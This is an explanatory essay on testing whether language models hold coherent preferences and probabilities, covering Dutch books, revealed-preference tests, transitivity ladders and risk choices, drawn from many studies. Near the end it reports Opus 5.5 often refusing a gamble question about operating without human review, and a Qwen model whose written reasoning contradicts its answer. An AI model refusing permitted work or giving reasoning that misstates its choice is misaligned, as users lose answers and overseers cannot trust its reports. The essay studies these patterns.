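A formal choice problem can be put into words in many ways. Andrews proposes writing several descriptions of each problem and counting any contradictions between the model's answers as violations. For example, "saves 90 patients in 100" and "loses 10 patients in 100" describe the same outcomes, so a model that accepts a treatment under the first description but rejects it under the second has conflicting preferences.

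As with redescribed outcomes, the experimenter has to judge which descriptions are equivalent, preferably before the test. A reader may take "loses 10 in 100" as a hint that the writer is against the treatment, so neutral wording helps.

The order of the options is easier to deal with, because it should almost never matter. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, picked the same letter nearly every time. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can ruin a test, because a model that always answered "A" would pass Allais's test of independence.

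The usual remedy is to ask every question twice, swapping the options the second time. Suppose an option's score rises by 1 when it is listed first, and the model would otherwise score portfolio X 0.4 higher than portfolio Y. X then leads by 1.4 when it is first, and Y leads by 0.6 when it is first. Half the difference between these leads is 0.4, which is X's advantage without the effect of position. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tests whether models have coherent values, also pools the answers from both orders.

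But users may never see the preference that the corrected result describes. In this example the model usually picks whichever portfolio comes first. Pooling makes it look as if it mildly prefers X, just as it made Davidson and Carlsmith's participants look more consistent than they were. The correction makes sense for testing whether a model has an underlying ranking, but a test of whether its advice is consistent should also report the effect of position. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats each order as a separate test, and none of the five models passed a test of transitivity in both orders at every level of severity.

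### Can the model decline to choose?

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* describes two states of the world and ends with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." A model that obeys must choose one of the two, so it cannot violate completeness. Buchanan and Foster report a completeness score, defined as the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758, but this may reflect how it formats its answers more than gaps in its preferences.

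In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking one. Those two answers made up from 48% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. When the same models have to pick a value, an experimenter can build a complete ranking from comparisons the models would otherwise have left open.

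Letting a model decline to choose does not fully solve the problem, because it may not decline when it should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which some selection problems had no solution, so the correct answer was "none of the above". GPT-5.2 gave that answer 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. A model could also answer "depends" when it shouldn't, because it tends to give diplomatic answers to moral questions.

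A ranking found through forced choice is not always an artifact of the method. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models had to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. After the experimenters added the option "Can't be answered", the models' preferences among types of source were still transitive, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking.

A better test for gaps is to add a dollar to one option, as with the egg and the wedding album. If a model picks each option about half the time both with and without the dollar, that suggests a gap rather than indifference. The experimenter first has to check that the model prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. She should also report refusals. Some invalid answers may be a model's way of declining to choose, but Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that only four reported how many answers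 were invalid.

### Preference, obedience or memory?

If a model is told to make as much money as possible, the experiment may test its arithmetic rather than its preferences. In both of Allais's choices, B pays more on average, so a model that follows the instruction and calculates correctly will choose B twice. Those choices satisfy independence, but they show only that the model can calculate averages and follow instructions.

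A role can also give the model a goal. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich person's prompt included the words "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor person's included "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". The poor gambler played 34 times as many rounds as the rich one. Nobody told the model to play for that long, as the paper notes, but its behaviour may still show how it interprets the instruction rather than how much risk it would choose without one.

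One solution is to include options that the instruction gives no reason to choose between. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a choice between a safe exit and three risky investments that all lose 10% on average but differ in how widely their results vary. A model trying to maximise its expected money has a reason to take the exit, but no reason to prefer one risky investment to another. If it consistently picks the most variable one, something else must explain the choice. Buchanan and Foster instead leave the goal open and ask which portfolio the model prefers. Even then, the model may be guessing what a typical user would want.

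A model's answer to a famous problem may also come from memory. It may choose 1A and 2A because it has read Savage, or 1A and 2B because it has read that most people do. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reworded some well-known tests to find out whether earlier exposure had raised the models' scores. Changing the prizes, probabilities and story also helps, and a computer can generate unlimited new problems of the same form.

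A model can also know a textbook answer without choosing by it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) used the coin game that Bernoulli discussed. The models had to work out the game's infinite expected payoff before saying how much they would pay to play. Of the 28 answers at each temperature setting, 23 were still finite, with a median of $10 or $20. These could be sensible judgements, but the models' training text also includes the claim that sensible people offer only a few dollars.

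### Could a random chooser pass?

Adding goods to a budget test is easy when the subject is an AI model, but Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that it makes the test less demanding if the number of budgets stays the same. In their example with two budgets, random purchases satisfy GARP about 82% of the time with two goods and 95% with three. As the number of goods grows, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast, as long as relative prices keep varying.

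Purchases can form a forbidden circle only if at least one of them is weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. Someone who divides her money at random among a hundred goods usually spends a little on each, so her purchases are rarely weighted heavily enough towards those goods, just as a hundred coin tosses rarely give 80 heads.

This is compatible with Dembo and colleagues' finding that a third account made their test much harder to pass by luck, because they tested expected utility, which restricts choices in ways that GARP alone does not. Andrews hopes that tests with many goods will reveal more violations than earlier two-good tests on models did. Such tests will also need many more budgets and a comparison with simulated random choosers. Wang and colleagues made that comparison and found that all four of their models scored significantly higher than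 random choice.

Doing better than random choice is still a low standard. A one-line program that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP perfectly, because it makes the same choices as someone maximizing the product of the two quantities.

### Andrews's proposal

Most tests of models look for particular mistakes. Andrews argues that representation theorems allow better tests because they have the form "if and only if". By Afriat's theorem, for instance, if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, those purchases would pass any other test of utility maximisation, though new purchases may fail.

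These checks can also be scored without correct answers. We can't check a forecast's accuracy until we know the outcome, and many choices have no correct answer. Consistency depends only on how the answers relate to each other, so a computer can generate the problems, put them to a model and score the results without anyone judging individual answers. Andrews suggests using the scores to train models as well as to evaluate them, by penalising inconsistent answers.

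Andrews uses three theorems that, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's, apply to finite lists of answers. The first is Afriat's, for which the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI. (A set of purchases can have a CCEI of 1 and still break GARP if a bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random makes this practically impossible.) The second theorem concerns probabilities alone, and the third concerns probabilities together with utilities.

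### De Finetti's theorem and the largest sure profit

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses a person money whatever happens, even though each bet is fair by her own stated probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a person's stated probabilities obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If someone's probabilities are consistent, they give every bet at those odds an average profit of zero. Any combination of the bets also averages zero, so it can't win in every case. For the other half, each list of probabilities can be treated as a point in space. The consistent lists form a solid shape with flat sides. A flat surface can separate the shape from any point outside it, and the tilt of that surface gives the sizes of the bets that are certain to win.

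To measure how inconsistent a list is, we can look for the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. A bet with stake b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake means selling the bet instead of buying it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's largest sure profit is

L = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

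For each set of stakes, we find the outcome that is worst for the bettor. We then choose the stakes that make this worst result as good as possible. The condition on the right limits the total stake to 1, since otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. L is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

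Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in units of the share's usual daily variation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These can't both happen, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should be 0.7833. When asked about that range separately, the model gave 0.8167.

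A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3 = 0.2722, so the bettor receives about 0.0111 upfront.

| The next day's return | Bets bought pay | Bet sold costs | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.0111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.0111 |
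| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |

The profit can also be understood without betting, as the smallest amount such that changing each stated probability by at most that amount can make them consistent. Here, raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the largest by 0.0111 makes them consistent.

A test that checked only whether the probabilities of each event and its opposite add up to 1 could have missed this mistake. The linear program covers every relation between the events in the list. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so models can be compared only on the same list.

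### Fifteen models and a hundred days of share prices

Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on 15 models. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two shares for each day. They gave the model a share's last 60 daily returns, usually without the share's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. In the basic version, they asked about each event in a separate session. Including all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

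Average sure profits ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, a bettor could guarantee 0.2 against someone who gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 70%. Even the lowest average is about 40 times the profit that rounding to four decimal places could produce.

The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors (Brier scores) all between 0.197 and 0.216. But the rankings by consistency and by accuracy were very similar, so the more consistent models tended to forecast better.

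Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked especially consistent in early trials. Since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, chance wasn't the main cause of its inconsistency. When one prompt contained all 14 events, the sure profit almost disappeared. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped, but pairing largely unrelated events made the answers worse. As in Filbry and colleagues' results, the model can apply the rules of probability when the prompt includes the related questions, but it doesn't seem to consider those questions otherwise.

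More information sometimes made the forecasts less consistent. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but a news headline about the company and step-by-step instructions for making a forecast each made them much less consistent.

The experimenters also added a personal note from the imaginary user to each question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes significantly increased the sure profit, in some cases by a factor of ten. In one of the most harmful notes, the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but reports a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%. If this note draws every answer towards 70%, the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%.

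This last result is harder to interpret than the others because the note gives different information in different sessions. In one session the user thinks a rise has a 70% chance, and in another the user thinks the opposite has a 70% chance. Someone who gives even a little weight to the user's opinion could reasonably answer differently in the two sessions, so their answers wouldn't fit a single set of beliefs. Nobody could defend the effect of the coffee or the phone battery this way.

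The test also works for events whose outcomes nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of the return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

A model could have consistent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for this in 2015. Suppose someone can buy tickets that pay $10 each if it rains tomorrow, and others that pay $10 each if it stays dry.

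| Round | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 | 4 | $14 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | 2 | 6 | $8 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The first purchase would have cost $9 in round 2, more than she spent, so we can infer only that she prefers the first to the second. But in round 1 she bought more rain tickets than dry ones, although rain tickets cost twice as much. If extra money is never worth more to her when she already has more, this makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In round 2 the prices were equal and she bought more dry tickets, so by the same reasoning she must think dry weather is at least as likely as rain, and no single set of probabilities fits both rounds.

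Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and possible events. We compare pairs of payoffs, with the larger one on the left, and choose the pairs so that each round and each event appears as often on the left as on the right. The person's beliefs and budgets then cancel out, leaving only prices. If we divide the left-hand price in each pair by the right-hand price and multiply the results, the axiom requires the product to be at most 1. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases satisfy this condition exactly when some set of probabilities and some utility function, for a person who doesn't seek risk, explain them all.

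Dembo and colleagues have run tests of this kind on people. In August 2026 Andrews wrote that nobody seemed to have run one on a language model. In the closest work Andrews cites, researchers elicited probabilities from models and compared them with the models' decisions. The stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. Echenique and Saito's test would not rely on stated probabilities, because it derives a model's beliefs from its purchases.

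### What the scores leave out

Andrews stresses that consistency isn't enough for good behaviour. A model that satisfies every axiom acts on a set of probabilities and a utility function, but both could be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but the forecaster's advice would ruin anyone who followed it.

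Choosing which axioms to test also takes judgement, because the theorems don't establish which axioms a model should satisfy. Full expected utility rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people would want in a system that faces real uncertainty. It also rules out valuing money more in some situations than in others, as someone might if falling ill would leave her with large medical bills. Weaker sets of axioms allow for these attitudes, and economists have developed tests for several of these sets that work on finite data. A developer who trains a model to satisfy the full expected utility axioms teaches it to treat the typical choices with Ellsberg's urn as mistakes.

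## Do language models satisfy the preference axioms?

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early study, had a GPT model divide budgets in four kinds of decision. The model had higher CCEI scores than human participants in all four, and simulated random choosers scored lower than both. The model also responded to price changes more than people did, so its high scores did not come from ignoring prices.

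Later studies used a much wider range of choices, and their results differ. Most find few circular preferences, but models do far worse on stricter tests of consistency among their choices.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* reports how 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The answers varied, so the researchers let the utility of each outcome vary too, around an average μ with variance σ²:

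P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, converts the difference in average utilities into a probability. If a parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a goldfish's and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

Some set of averages and variances will always fit the choices best, and the averages will always form a ranking, so finding a best fit is not evidence that a model satisfies the axioms. The informative test is whether utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predict its other choices, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

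The researchers also estimated how often a model's answers about three outcomes would be cyclic, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Answers chosen by coin toss would be cyclic 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the largest models.

The rate of cyclic answers depends on how decisive a model is as well as how consistent it is. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair only 70% of the time. Its answers will form a cycle 21% of the time. If it picks the higher-ranked option 95% of the time, the rate falls to about 5%. Larger models were more decisive, which explains some of the decline. Still, if the rate is below 1%, truly cyclic preferences must be rare.

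To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list. They estimated a lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The average error was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. But the average error doesn't show whether a model would pass Allais's test, which depends on a few lotteries with carefully chosen probabilities.

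### When a model can say it has no preference

*Utility Engineering* also used the fitted utilities to calculate how GPT-4o traded off lives in different countries. The calculation implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others, much as before, on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

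This is a serious problem for the exchange rates but a much smaller one for the transitivity finding, because an agent that is indifferent between all 11 countries has transitive preferences.

"No preference" may also be tactful rather than sincere. A model that values all lives equally should prefer saving eleven people in one country to saving ten in another. If it still answered "No preference" after the eleventh life was added, that would reveal a gap, as adding a dollar can with the egg and the wedding album.

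Khan and colleagues found that smaller changes in format also affect models' answers. They put 180 survey questions to five models, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. A model could therefore rank options consistently within each format but differently from one format to another.

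### Is a happier person worth more than an alligator?

A ranking of a fixed list can look coherent even if it doesn't extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by changing one feature of an outcome at a time. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after checking that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked the steps in the intended order.

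The models first compared steps on the same ladder and picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, answering each question 20 times, with the options swapped in half of the repetitions. A better version of an outcome should win against the same alternative at least as often as a worse one, so a model passed for a given ladder and alternative only if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next better one. On average, models passed in 59.5% of these cases.

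The slides that accompany the paper, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, include an example in which the fixed alternative is saving one alligator from death. The ladder describes a person's happiness over ten minutes:

| Step | The person feels |
|---|---|
| 1 | a faint flicker of contentment |
| 2 | slight pleasantness |
| 3 | mild happiness |
| 4 | happiness |
| 5 | notably strong happiness |
| 6 | happiness equal to the best moment of their life |
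| 7 | happiness greater than ever before |

Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 Hybrid model chose the person over the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. It was more willing to let the alligator die for someone's mild happiness than for their ordinary happiness.

Some of the gap between 97.3% and 59.5% comes from the scoring. The higher figure is the success rate on single comparisons, while the lower one is the pass rate for six steps in a row without a fall. If a model got each step right 97.3% of the time, independently, it would get all six right only 0.973⁶ = 85% of the time. Under the same assumption, a 59.5% pass rate corresponds to about an 8% chance of a fall at each step.

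The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the two tasks. When two levels of happiness appear side by side, the model can pick the greater one without working out how much either is worth. But when each appears with the alligator in a separate session, the model has to value happiness consistently across sessions. Models' probability estimates were inconsistent in the same way, and became much more consistent when one prompt contained all the related questions.

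A fall in the rate counts as a failure whether or not the model's preferences are circular. Suppose a model picks ordinary happiness over mild happiness, but picks mild happiness over the alligator 60% of the time and ordinary happiness over the alligator only 40% of the time. Its most frequent choices form a circle. If the rates were 90% for mild happiness and 80% for ordinary happiness, the model would prefer both to the alligator, and there would be no circle.

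The test is also too easy in one respect. A model that always saved the alligator would pass, because its rate would be zero at every step and so never fall. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which got the highest score (80.1%) when it reasoned before answering. Its average rates hardly changed between the two ends of the ladders, and a statistical test found a clear trend in only 58% of its comparisons, the lowest share of any model. Its choices may have been more coherent than those of the other models, or just less sensitive to the steps.

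### Why one study finds transitivity and another doesn't

Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They collected 60,000 choices and ran 600 tests. Half tested weak stochastic transitivity, and half tested whether a mixture of transitive orders could explain the choices. Only 11 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those were tests of the mixture explanation. The other 589 may include inconclusive results as well as passes.

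*Do large language models rank moral values?* reports much worse results. Five models judged which of two acts was morally worse. Across the pairs, the acts violated seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all.

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The most frequent picks fit one ranking | 36 |
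| A mixture of rankings could explain the picks | 13 |
| In every pair, at least 90% of picks fit one ranking | 8 |

The 36 sets in the first row are far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided each choice between two of seven principles, the choices would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

The two studies treat noise differently. Song and colleagues counted a violation only if the choices were at least three times as likely without assuming transitivity as with it. In the moral study, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the models, so they had no sampling error to allow for, and even a small violation could count as a failure.

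The requirements themselves also differ in ways that don't simply make one stricter than another. Imagine three models choosing between A, B and C.

| | Hesitant model | Uneven model | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Picks B over C | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Picks A over C | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Most frequent picks fit a ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ties |
| A mixture of rankings could explain the picks | Yes | No | Yes |
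| A beats C at least as often as B does | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every pick is at least 90% certain | No | No | No |
| Chance of answering in a circle | 21% | 33% | 25% |

The uneven model clearly ranks A above B and B above C but fails three of the four requirements, while the coin-tosser, which has no preferences, fails only one. *Utility Engineering* would report the last row, and Ajayi and colleagues' ladders test the requirement that A beat C at least as often as B beats C.

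All 11 violations in Song and colleagues' results came from the chat and instruct versions of Llama, which Meta had trained further to act as assistants, and seven came from a single small model. The base versions, without that training, had none, but this may be because they had weaker preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always named the first gamble would have seemed to pick each gamble half the time, like the coin-tosser, and would have passed.

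Averaging can also create a ranking that was never there. When the moral study averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both of the first two requirements, and all four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had done the same. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

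| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Most frequent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | A circle |
| Second set | 20% | 45% | 90% | The opposite circle |
| Average | 55% | 67.5% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. *Utility Engineering* pools the two orders before it checks for circular preferences, so the pooling could account for some of the coherence it reports.

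Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had only an expected return and a standard deviation, so any stable trade-off between the two would produce a ranking. Their transitivity score also records only which option the model favours, not how strongly.

The models Buchanan and Foster tested did worse when scoring took the strength of their preferences into account. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing between those two. If the odds of choosing A over B rise from 2:1 to 4:1, the model still favours A, but its score falls from 1 to 2/3. This test produced one of the models' two weakest results. The other was their tendency to favour a particular letter when the two portfolios were identical.

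### Do size, reasoning and further training help?

*Utility Engineering* found that coherence rises with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern on their ladders. These are the pass rates for the models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
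| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one. This is a guess, and because the pass rate is flawed, differences of a few points may not mean much.

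Reasoning had a more consistent effect, raising the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano overtook the full GPT-5.4 without it. The gains were small for ladders about religion and personal freedom, where the models had done worst. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement about these subjects in their training text. But only three of the 100 ladders were about personal freedom and one was about religion, too few to say much about either.

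Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Some of the questions specified a clear goal, while others left the choice of goal to the model. Where the goal was clear, some of the gain from reasoning may simply be better arithmetic.

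A model can also keep most of its consistency while its preferences change drastically. When Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen model to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly.

The evidence on post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is harder to interpret. GLM-4.5's base version passed 10.1% of the time on the ladders, compared with 79.5% for the assistant version without reasoning. MINT Lab takes this as strong evidence that a base model is a blend of many possible characters and that post-training selects among them.

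But the researchers measured the two versions differently. For the base model, they used the probabilities it gave each answer, which are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. For the assistant, they collected 20 answers at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always repeats itself, so neighbouring steps often tied, which counted as a pass. When they measured how closely a steadily rising or falling curve fitted the rates, the base model scored 0.964 and the assistant 0.957. The base model's preferences seem to have moved in the right direction about as reliably as the assistant's.

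Further training can change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to have each of several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A company could presumably train a model to be consistent too, as Andrews proposes.

### Are newer models consistent because they calculate?

A model could become consistent about gambles just by learning to always pick the option with the highest expected value, since that rule satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

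*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that this has happened. The researchers offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which a model stopped choosing the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5.

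Over the same period, OpenAI's models became much less sensitive to how the question was asked. The older models came closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts in one prompt or wrote out their reasoning first. Both make expected value easier to calculate, which suggests that the newer models are steadier because they calculate it. The answers of Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also barely changed when the researchers reworded the question in dozens of ways.

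The researchers then put similar gambles into 21 situations, using stories such as one about a pension fund or a new crop variety, and varying who would benefit and what the tokens were for. The story changed the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 situations, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 and GPT-4o in 10. It changed the choices of the newer models in these three families in at most one situation, the pension fund.

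Most of the older models could already calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most models had stated an expected value, usually the right one, in at least 93% of these cases. GPT-4o did so in only 52% and Llama 3.3 in 31%. In several families, the older model let the story outweigh the numbers more often than its successor did. Even among choices of the option with the higher expected value, the share in which the model never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

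A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it chose something. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a Qwen model considers whether it would prefer $20 or $30, concludes that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, and then answers $30. But written reasoning isn't the only evidence for the explanation from calculation, since the switching points also moved towards expected value.

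But it can't be the whole explanation. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, the least GPT-5.6 would accept in place of the gamble fell from the gamble's expected value to about 8% below it, and the least Claude Sonnet 5 would accept fell from 10% below to 24% below. A model that always maximised expected money would not change in this way, but one that maximised expected utility could, because an extra dollar can matter less to someone who already has millions. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk. Those models had to answer in a single token, which left no room to calculate. They were also choosing investments, the only subject on which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly cautious in Mikaelson and colleagues' stories.

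Some models also chose consistently without following expected value. When the worse result in a story had a drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, a model might refuse the gamble even at good odds, however the researchers worded the question. Its choices were less consistent when the worse result was just a lower number and the story gave no indication of whether caution was appropriate. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model chooses consistently when the situation leaves it with one clear rule, whatever that rule is.

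Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the general trend, as it was strongly averse to risk in six of 13 stories. For a pension fund, it chose a lower but certain return over an even chance of 12% or 2%, on the grounds that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is coherent, because the axioms don't require anyone to value every extra dollar equally. A test that equates rationality with maximising expected monetary value would wrongly count this choice as irrational.

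Other results for Anthropic's models are harder to defend. Opus 5's switching point for the plain token gamble moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. In a story about how many decisions the model should be free to make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

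So more capable models do seem to be more consistent when they can calculate the answer. A model can't calculate how much human happiness is worth an alligator's life, and on questions like that the larger GPT-5.4 models were not reliably more coherent than the smaller ones. Running the ladders on GPT-5.6 would be a good test of whether this difference matters. If its consistency comes from arithmetic, it should do little better on them than its predecessors. It would also be useful to test lotteries like Allais's, because every gamble in Mikaelson and colleagues' study had even odds, and people violate independence mostly when some of the probabilities are very small.

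## Do a model's consistent choices show that it has preferences?

A single ranking can predict most of a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes. If a person chose this consistently, we would expect the same ranking to affect what she works for, what she advises and what she says when nobody gives her a list of options. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether a model's ranking also affects its behavior in these ways.

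### Will a model work for what it prefers?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the pairwise-choice experiment from *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The models chose between outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals and adopting policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average.

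The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which was in the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges, which were not told the outcomes, compared the two pieces of work. Zhou and Ackerman also made three comparisons that did not depend on the models' rankings.

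| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's work won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high | Reward the model ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Extra plea to do well | No extra plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Success funds something harmful | No mention of funding | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

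The models could produce better work when asked, and the judges could recognise it. But the rewards made almost no difference to the quality of their work. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the preferred reward, and the advantage did not grow with the difference in utility. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change this.

These models were not doing their best, so we can't explain the lack of difference by saying that effort is no burden to them and they might try their hardest for either reward. Adding an extra plea had easily produced better work than the ordinary prompt, but prompts with highly ranked rewards did not. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

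The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect of these rewards on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences. A translator may want her client to fund a hospital rather than a concert hall and still translate with equal care for either, because careful work is her job. Similarly, a model trained to follow instructions may put in as much effort as the prompt asks for, whatever it would choose if given the choice. It may also ignore a promise because the sponsor is imaginary, although its original choices between outcomes were just as hypothetical. Cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the most capable models.

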